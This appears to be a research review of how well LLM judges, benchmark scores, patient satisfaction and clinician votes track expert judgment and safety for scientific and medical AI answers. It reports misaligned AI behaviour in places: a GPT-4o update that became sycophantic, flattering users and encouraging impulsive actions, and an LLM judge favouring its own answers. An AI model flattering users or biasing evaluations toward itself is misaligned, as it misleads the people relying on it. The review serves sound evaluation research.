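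This doesn't prove that Opus was wrong. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, though they didn't test this. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor result.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found large disagreements over rankings in medicine too. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice and had 149 US physicians compare the answers given by OpenEvidence and three general models. Each physician judged answers to questions from their own specialty. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

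The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the others. The average tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers although the physicians had ranked them last. Combining the three judges gave a tau of −0.07, so their biases did not cancel out. These values probably make the judges look worse than they were, because swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking of only four changes tau by 0.33, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy.

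### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

For scientific answers, Hwang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of the two levels. Their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, uses questions from real users and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It has four metrics: citation precision, citation recall, answer recall (the share of key points that the report covers) and answer relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question). A language model compiles the key points for each question.

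The five experts came from a freelance site. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree, and one of them specialised in mathematics instead of computer science. They worked in three settings:

| Setting | Questions | Experts | Pairs of reports | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 from the benchmark | 5 | 600, each judged twice | Overall preference |
| Near-expert | 20 that experts chose as within or near their field | 4 | 60 | Separate ratings, then preference |
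| Deep-expert | 25 that experts wrote on topics they knew intimately | 5 | 75 | Separate ratings, then preference |

In the random setting, the score's ranking of the six systems had a tau of 0.40 with the experts' ranking. Most of the disagreement involved one system, Elicit:

| System | Experts' rank | Score's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, smaller fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
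| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Without Elicit, tau rises to 0.70. The ranks in the table give slightly higher values, 0.47 with Elicit and 0.80 without it. The published figures may be averages over the benchmark's two sets of 100 questions.

More questions would not fix the score's error on Elicit. Hwang and colleagues had put every report into the same format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's look worse to the experts than its designers intended. Researchers in a follow-up study also found Elicit's claims confusing. The score apparently did not reflect either problem. The result without Elicit is fair to report as a diagnosis, but 0.40 is the better guide to how the score would do on a new set of systems, since a developer can't know in advance which system's score will be wrong.

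On individual reports, tau was only 0.25. The score agreed with experts on 51.6% of all pairs, and on 62.4% of the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict. Some of its apparent errors were therefore on pairs where the experts disagreed.

The average of all four metrics matched the experts' preferences more often than any single metric did. Answer recall matched 47.3% of verdicts, citation precision 42.3%, citation recall 41.9% and answer relevance 34.5%, which is close to guessing. The average probably does better because the metrics capture different things that experts care about.

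Changing the LLM judge made little difference to overall agreement, which ranged from 51.5% to 57.1% across six runs with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Han and Kim found much larger differences between judges, perhaps because they asked the judges only which response served the user better. Specific instructions to check claims and key points leave less room for a judge's preferences to affect the result.

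### One vote or separate ratings

Hwang and colleagues compared each metric with both the overall preferences and the separate ratings from the near-expert and deep-expert settings:

| Metric | Near-experts' preference | Near-experts' rating of that quality | Deep experts' preference | Deep experts' rating of that quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
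| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Answer recall measures coverage fairly well, matching experts' own coverage ratings about 60% of the time. But it seems not to predict which report the experts preferred, because coverage did not decide their preference.

Citation precision gained almost nothing from separate ratings, but the experts and the LLM judge had often checked different claims. In the follow-up study, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim, and 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient 85% of the time. A developer who used the judge to approve single answers would let through claims that a careful reader would reject.

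### What expertise changes

Hwang and colleagues found that an LLM judge agreed less with deep experts than with near-experts, even though deep experts should make fewer mistakes. The judge's overall score matched 57.3% of deep experts' preferences and 65.0% of near-experts'. They conclude that LLM judges can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce a specialist's assessment.

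The difference in agreement is weak evidence for this. With 60 and 75 pairs, its margin of error is at least 16 percentage points, and testing reliably for a gap this size would take about 620 pairs per setting. The settings also differed in ways other than expertise. The deep experts wrote their own questions, the mathematician took part only in that setting, and another system replaced Elicit. On answer relevance, the judge matched deep experts' ratings more often than near-experts'.

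A second experiment supports the conclusion somewhat better. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages whose relevance the experts and the judge had disagreed about, along with the judge's reasoning where it was available. In both settings, the experts insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to adopt the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. The contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 decisions as independent even though at most five people made them.

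Larger datasets also suggest that LLM judges agree more with less specialised people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used general, non-medical comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

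In health, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges matched dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and clinical psychologists' 64%. The study used 25 prompts and ten experts in each field. It had no lay raters, so it can't show whether expertise lowered the agreement. The LLM judges are also several generations old.

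The deep-expert setting is the only one in which the person judging a report had also written the question, so its figure of 57.3% is the study's closest estimate of how well the score predicts an asker's preference. However, these askers were specialists who wrote questions for a study, not people who needed an answer.

### Differences between experts

The experts also valued different qualities. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall preferences with that expert's separate ratings of qualities such as relevance and coverage. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to relevance and citation support.

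Each expert rated reports for at most ten questions in these settings, so some of the differences are probably noise. But the repeat judgments in SciArena also suggested lasting differences in taste, and Jha reports that two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of items.

If experts weigh qualities differently, no score with fixed weights can match all of them. ScholarQA-CS2 gives its four metrics equal weight, which may suit the average expert but not one who cares mostly about citations. A product could let users set the weights. A validation study should recruit more people, because replacing one of five experts could noticeably change the result.

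### Designing a validation study

A developer who wants to know whether a score predicts satisfaction should recruit people like the intended users and have them judge answers to their own questions. For a patient-facing product, the judges should be patients, and clinicians should check safety separately. Overall votes are enough to check a ranking of systems, but testing a particular metric requires separate ratings, as the results for answer recall show.

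The choice of systems also affects how well a score appears to match expert judgment. On pairs from the best and worst of the six systems, the score agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other (83.7% versus 73.1%). On pairs from the top two, it agreed with them less often than they agreed with each other (43.4% versus 55.3%). *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which ROUGE's correlation with human judgments fell to nearly zero among systems with similar scores. A validation study should therefore include systems about as similar as those the developer will choose between, and report how often experts agree with each other on the same pairs.

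A small set of systems can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked six models identically even though they disagreed on single items. Changing the group of judges typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, too little to change that ranking. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places.

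The source of the questions may matter too. In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians rated the general models above OpenEvidence on questions from clinicians who were using a GPT system. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence's users, and their physicians preferred OpenEvidence. The company also sent out the surveys. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank from 25 points to 14 on questions from HealthBench, so the source probably explains only part of the conflict between the studies. A developer should sample questions from the people who will use the product, rather than from users of one of the systems under test.

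Finally, the study should check for bias for or against each system, which an overall agreement figure can hide, by comparing how often the score rates each system higher with how often people prefer it. In the invented example, people preferred system A on 60% of questions, while the biased score rated it higher on 42%. Votes on about 95 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap, so this check needs relatively few votes.

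## Whether patients are satisfied with answers that serve them well

A study that has patients rate answers to their own questions measures the satisfaction of the people who asked, but not whether the advice was good. Patients could be just as pleased with bad advice if they can't recognise it. Most of the studies below address this indirectly, by asking members of the public to imagine a medical problem and then rate an answer or decide what to do.

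### What satisfies caregivers

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (July 2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues surveyed 191 American caregivers of children. They had GPT-4o answer each of 40 questions about common childhood infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read three questions with two answers apiece and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for overall satisfaction and for eight qualities. This produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

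Before seeing any answers, the caregivers also rated how important each quality was to them. The table compares this with how strongly each quality predicted their satisfaction:

| Quality | Importance beforehand | Odds ratio for satisfaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middling | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) |
| Thoroughness | Middling | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) |
| Accuracy | High | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) |
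| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) |
| Credibility | High | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Empathy and warmth | Low | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) |
| Clarity | Middling | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) |
| Comprehensiveness | Middling | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) |

If the other seven ratings stay the same, one extra point for usefulness multiplies the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53. A caregiver with an even chance of giving at least a 4 would then have a 72% chance. An extra point for accuracy instead would raise the chance to 64%. The gap between usefulness and accuracy is borderline at best, so the order of the top few qualities is uncertain. The evidence is clearer that style and warmth matter more to caregivers than they expect.

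"Accuracy" here means only that an answer seemed correct to the caregiver. Huang and colleagues left out potential harm and agreement with clinical guidelines because judging those takes medical training. Their analysis therefore can't show whether caregivers were more satisfied with answers that were correct. One person also gave all nine ratings of an answer at the same time, so a good overall impression could have raised them all and inflated the odds ratios.

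Of the caregivers' 415 negative comments, 120 complained that an answer was too long or slow to reach the point, and 116 that it lacked detail. Huang and colleagues found that caregivers who asked for detail usually wanted something specific, such as the next step, a recognised source or the reason for a recommendation. Several wanted to know which symptoms meant they should see a doctor, and how soon. One said that vague guidance could lead a parent to wait when the child should already be in the emergency room.

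A clear statement of when to seek help makes an answer safer and more satisfying. Tone is harder to get right for everyone. Caregivers praised a warm or natural tone in 118 comments, called answers too cold in 77 and found them overly empathetic in 37. They also tended to welcome a disclaimer on a question about doses or serious symptoms but found the same disclaimer patronising on a routine question. An automatic score that rewarded warmth or disclaimers in every answer would not reflect these differences.

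### Whether lay readers notice inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether an answer's actual accuracy affects how lay people rate it. The figures here are from that preprint. *NEJM AI* published the final version in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The team took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians said whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. Using their verdicts, the team chose 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate ones, and added 30 answers by doctors. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

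| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Tendency to follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants were more satisfied with the accurate AI answers than with the less accurate ones, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a lay reader would be more satisfied with a randomly chosen accurate answer than with a randomly chosen less accurate one about 56% of the time. Length can't explain the similar ratings, since all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words.

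Errors are hard to spot in an answer that has the cautious tone of good medical advice. For example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader would need to know the cause of the condition to see that GPT-3 was wrong.

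The study probably overstates how badly lay readers do, for two reasons. An answer counted as less accurate even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so many of these answers may have been only slightly wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians judge AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have had no errors for readers to notice.

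The comparison with doctors is even weaker. HealthTap's doctors wrote short forum replies, which participants found harder to understand than the AI's answers. The less accurate AI answers had higher average ratings than the doctors' replies for validity, trust and satisfaction, but none of the differences was significant. It is safer to conclude that satisfaction was a poor indicator of inaccuracy than that people preferred inaccurate advice.

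### A trial of people using chatbots

With a more accurate model, patients would need to catch fewer errors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with help from a model that does well on its own. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the trial ran between August and October 2024.

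Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 decisions per group.

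The models lost much of their advantage once people used them:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the groups using a model. No group using a model chose the right response more than 44.2% of the time, and none differed significantly from the control group on this measure. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average.

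The first drop in the table came largely from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. Small differences in what people mentioned could greatly change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

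The second drop came from participants choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

The fall from about 95% to under 35% somewhat exaggerates the problem, because naming one relevant condition counted as correct, so an answer that listed several had more chances to be right. The choice of response allowed only one answer, and the gap there was much smaller, at least about 12 percentage points. But the control group's results, which don't depend on the models' scores, give no sign that these chatbots helped.

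People who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes (p < 0.0001), even though they chose the right response no more often and were worse at identifying what might be wrong. They were about as confident in their decisions as the control group. A company that judged the product by willingness to recommend it would have considered it a success. Users of the other two models were not more willing to recommend them, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to be enough to produce this effect.

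### What exams and simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions from MedQA, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their exam accuracy was largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

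They then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right response 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

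Simulations could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people find difficult. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting real participants' accuracy in each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. For choosing a response, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33, so where simulated patients did ten percentage points better, real participants did only two or three points better. For naming conditions, the slopes were all slightly below zero.

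The slopes are weaker evidence against simulation than the gap in average accuracy, because each comes from only ten scenarios and has a margin of error of at least 0.25. The all-or-nothing results also spread the simulated scores between 0% and 100%, which flattens the slope even if simulated and real patients find the same scenarios hard. A better simulation might leave out symptoms as real patients do, but developers would first have to study real patients to learn which symptoms patients omit.

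An exam score shows that a model has the necessary knowledge, but not that a patient will benefit from it. HealthBench scores may not show patient benefit either, because language models generated most of the benchmark's conversations.

### Newer models

Current models are far more capable than the three in this trial. However, those three already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge alone would have helped participants little. Models would have to improve mainly by asking about symptoms users leave out and giving advice that is harder to misread. Newer models may well be better at both, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users.

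*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar argument about missing information. Standard tests give the model a well-organised case, whereas in a clinic the doctor has to draw it out of the patient. Taking this history matters a great deal. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based only on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

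OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, it typically advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The interval is very wide (3.7 to 36.6), but even the lower end is a large effect.

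OpenAI replied that people don't typically use the product this way and that it is designed for follow-up questions instead of a single response (Advisory Board, 2026). The objection is reasonable because follow-up questions could help a model recover the details that participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out. But OpenAI's case then depends on how real conversations go. John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board that tools like this need controlled trials before release.

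Syfrah lists one such trial with a newer model, in which lay people first judge a case unaided and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine. Recording the first judgment would show whether the model changes people's minds for the better. Bean and colleagues' design could show this only by comparing groups.

### Satisfied patients and their health

Medicine debated a similar question long before chatbots. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had answered a national survey, and had data on deaths for 36,428 of them. Compared with the least satisfied patients, the most satisfied had 8% lower odds of visiting an emergency department but 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They also spent 9% more on prescription drugs and had a 26% higher death rate (95% interval 5% to 53%). At that rate, if 40 in every 1,000 of the least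 satisfied patients died during the study, about 50 in every 1,000 of the most satisfied would have died.

One explanation is that some doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, which do harm. Fenton told ScienceBlog that patients should ideally be satisfied because doctors guide them towards the best care, not merely because doctors provide tests or treatments that may do more harm than good.

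The size of the effect on deaths is a reason for doubt, as Brenda Sirovich argued in a response quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, an online discussion of the study. She noted that the 26% excess in deaths far exceeded the effects on more immediate outcomes, such as the 12% excess in hospitalisations. If unnecessary care were killing people, it should probably affect how much care they get more than how many die.

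Fenton and colleagues adjusted for other differences between patients, but an unmeasured difference could still explain the result. Under a standard calculation called the E-value, an unmeasured factor could account for the whole 26% if it were about 1.8 times as common among the most satisfied patients and also multiplied the risk of death by about 1.8. Ratios of about 1.3 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

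Serious illness is an obvious possible explanation for the link between satisfaction and death, since very sick people see more of their doctors and may come to value them more. But *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, using later data from the same national survey, found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied. Poor health would therefore tend to hide this link, unless the patients closest to death are an exception.

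Most other research is more favourable. Patient Safety Learning's *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* summarises a 2013 review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues. Better patient experience was consistently associated with better health outcomes, more preventive care and closer adherence to medication, but the evidence on adverse events and the technical quality of care was more limited. A newer review of 30 studies, described in Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety*, also found positive links with safety, though not in every study. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites research in which patients who were more satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

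These findings can be compatible with those of Fenton and colleagues. Surveys of patient experience often ask about specific events, such as whether a doctor explained the side effects of a drug. Good explanations please patients and help them take the drug safely. But patients can also be pleased because they got what they asked for. In a 2018 study of American telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, Martinez and colleagues found that patients gave higher ratings when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic. Viruses cause most of these infections, so many of the prescriptions probably exposed patients to side effects without helping them.

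All of this research is observational, so it can show whether satisfied patients tend to do better or worse, but not what would happen if doctors or chatbots tried to raise satisfaction scores. The correlation is useful for deciding whether a hospital's scores are related to its patients' health. But a hospital might raise its scores by explaining treatments more clearly or by handing out more antibiotics, and the past correlation wouldn't show which it had done.

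### Approval as a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that gave user approval a larger role in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later.

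Automated evaluations before the release were positive, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

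OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. This fits the selection effect described earlier, in which training on a score also strengthens whatever else raises it. But the changes also affected how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects. The episode is therefore better evidence that user approval can fail to reveal a serious problem than that thumbs-up data caused this one.

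Users also helped to expose the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, they complained that the updated model was too eager to please, so they could recognise flattery once they had seen enough of it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would block a launch over problems such as hallucination and deception even when user tests looked good.

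The second change is likely to matter more for medical advice. Long-term satisfaction can reveal an annoying habit that users notice in answers every day, but patients rarely get enough feedback to recognise a dangerous answer.

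## Whether clinicians prefer the safer answer

Clinicians' votes ought to be a better guide to safety than patients' satisfaction, because clinicians can recognise dangerous advice that most patients would miss. Elhassan and colleagues argued in August 2026 that clinicians' votes are still a poor guide, but their data support the narrower claim that clinicians can favour a model that often fails on safety. When clinicians rated one of two answers as safer, they nearly always voted for it.

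### The MOOVE study

The votes come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), the EPFL group's platform. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, and a rating of −1 or lower counts as a failure. The 9,236 questions covered 76 specialties and ranged from one-line queries to long case descriptions. In an earlier version of the study, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 18,685 votes.

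The published results cover 12 of the 13 models. Preference strength here is the Bradley–Terry score:

| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Image cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
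| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, though it also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second from the bottom in preference but had one of the lowest rates of these failures.

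Elhassan and colleagues contrast the 18.0% failure rate of GPT-OSS, which led in preference, with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini came second in preference, so clinicians hardly rejected the safer option. The gap of 0.09 in strength means that GPT-OSS would win about 52% of votes between the two. A developer relying on the votes would have had almost no reason to choose one model over the other, even though GPT-OSS failed two and a half times as often. Average harmlessness ratings would not have helped much either, at 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.92 for Gemini.

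### Two correlations that disagree

Across the 12 models in the table, preference strength and harmlessness failures are practically uncorrelated (−0.06). A figure caption in the same paper gives a correlation of −0.61 and a rank correlation of −0.64.

The interpretation of the caption's −0.61 depends on how Elhassan and colleagues coded preference. If they used strength, the models clinicians preferred failed less often, which contradicts the paper's title. If they used rank, with 1 for the most preferred model, those models failed more often. The table supports neither reading. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference, because even its most extreme possible results would only move the table's rank correlation to −0.26 or 0.17.

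The figure from the table deserves more weight, since readers can check it against the individual models. But 12 models are too few to rule out a relationship. The 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, and the estimate depends heavily on GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 70B, without which the correlation would be −0.59.

Despite this uncertainty, one popular model with a high failure rate is enough to support the claim that preference does not guarantee safety. Supporting the stronger claim that clinicians' preferences are unrelated to safety across models would require data on many more models.

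### Different cases for different models

Both claims also require comparing failure rates between models, and those rates may not be comparable. Each specialty chose which models to test, and only some models received images such as ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians marked 89.9% of answers about ECGs as failing on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 3.6% of answers about reproductive health. A model with those failure rates would fail 12% of the time if 10% of its cases were ECGs and the rest concerned reproductive health, but 29% of the time if 30% were ECGs.

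Case difficulty affects votes less than failure rates because each vote compares two answers to the same case. A model that receives harder cases can therefore fail more often and still keep a high preference strength.

Images probably explain much of the pattern in accuracy. The five models with image cases failed on accuracy 26% to 42% of the time, and the other seven at most 18%. But images can't explain the harmlessness failures of the leader, GPT-OSS, because it had no image cases. Among the seven models without image cases, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is 0.22, again indistinguishable from zero with so few models. GPT-OSS may still have received more of the other difficult cases. Comparing failure rates only on cases that both models answered would settle this.

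The failure rates are also uncertain. Elhassan and colleagues report harmlessness failures of 22% on short case descriptions and 37% on long ones, yet no model in the table exceeds 18%. An overall rate can't be higher than every individual model's rate, so unless the thirteenth model did extremely badly, the two analyses must count failures differently. The rates for long and short answers in the section on length have the same problem. The finding that long answers failed more often is more reliable than the rates themselves.

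The two accuracy rates of 0.0% probably come from very few ratings. The interval for Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32, past the top of the scale.

### How single votes relate to safety ratings

For 5,168 votes, Elhassan and colleagues could compare the choice with the same clinician's ratings of both answers. The table shows how the chosen answer's rating compared with the rejected one's:

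| Quality | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

When clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness ratings, they voted for the safer one about 93% of the time (54 out of 58). When their accuracy ratings differed, they voted for the more accurate answer about 97% of the time.

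Elhassan and colleagues instead emphasise that 46.0% of votes carry no positive safety signal, meaning that the clinician rated the chosen answer as equally harmless or less harmless than the other. That figure is correct, but in most of those votes the clinician considered the two answers equally harmless, so the choice had to depend on something else. This doesn't show that clinicians put style ahead of safety. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

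The 93% may overstate how well votes track safety. The same clinician voted and rated, so a halo effect could have raised the preferred answer's harmlessness rating. Ratings from a second clinician who had not seen the vote would avoid this. The figure also counts a pair rated +1 and +2 the same as a pair rated −2 and +2, although only the second pair contains a dangerous answer.

A more useful statistic would be how often clinicians chose an answer rated −1 or lower over one rated 0 or higher. The published tables don't include it, but the MOOVE team could calculate it from the existing data. This rate could be much higher than the overall 7% of votes that went against the safer answer if dangerous answers are often fluent and detailed.

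### Whether completeness is a surface feature

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features predict a vote. They fitted one regression to the differences in harmlessness and accuracy ratings, another to refusals and advice to seek care, and a third to what they call surface features, namely length, clarity and completeness. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-*R*², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction:

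| Features in the regression | Pseudo-*R*² | Typical probability given to the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Refusal and advice to seek care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The last column converts the pseudo-*R*² into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the regression assigned to the choices clinicians made.

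Elhassan and colleagues divide each of the first three values by their sum and report that surface features account for 51.6% of explained preference and safety for 48.3%. But surface features and safety ratings mostly predict the same part of preference, so these shares do not measure separate influences. The safety and surface values add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 for all features together. Adding safety ratings and behaviour to the surface features raises the fit by only 0.143, and adding surface features and behaviour to the safety ratings raises it by 0.180.

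Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd in medicine. An answer about ibuprofen that never mentions bleeding is dangerous because it is incomplete. Clarity can also affect safety, if a reader could misunderstand a dose. Of the three features, only length is clearly superficial, and the analysis does not give its separate contribution. The 51.6% is therefore weak evidence that presentation misleads clinicians.

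The value for refusals and advice to seek care is tiny mostly because they were rare. Refusals made up about 5% of short answers and 2% of long ones. A feature that is usually absent from both answers can't explain many votes, even if clinicians react strongly to it when it appears.

### Reversing votes that conflict with the ratings

The adjusted ranking that Elhassan and colleagues propose reverses a vote if the clinician rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. The losing answer had a higher harmlessness rating in 4.0% of votes and a higher accuracy rating in 2.1%, so the rule would reverse between 4.0% and 6.1% of the votes with paired ratings. Reversing these votes changed the order of the models.

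The rule has a flaw when accuracy and harmlessness favor different answers. Suppose a clinician rates answer A +2 for accuracy and +1 for harmlessness, and answer B +1 for accuracy and +2 for harmlessness. The rule gives the win to whichever answer the clinician votes against, because B was more harmless if the vote is for A, and A was more accurate if the vote is for B.

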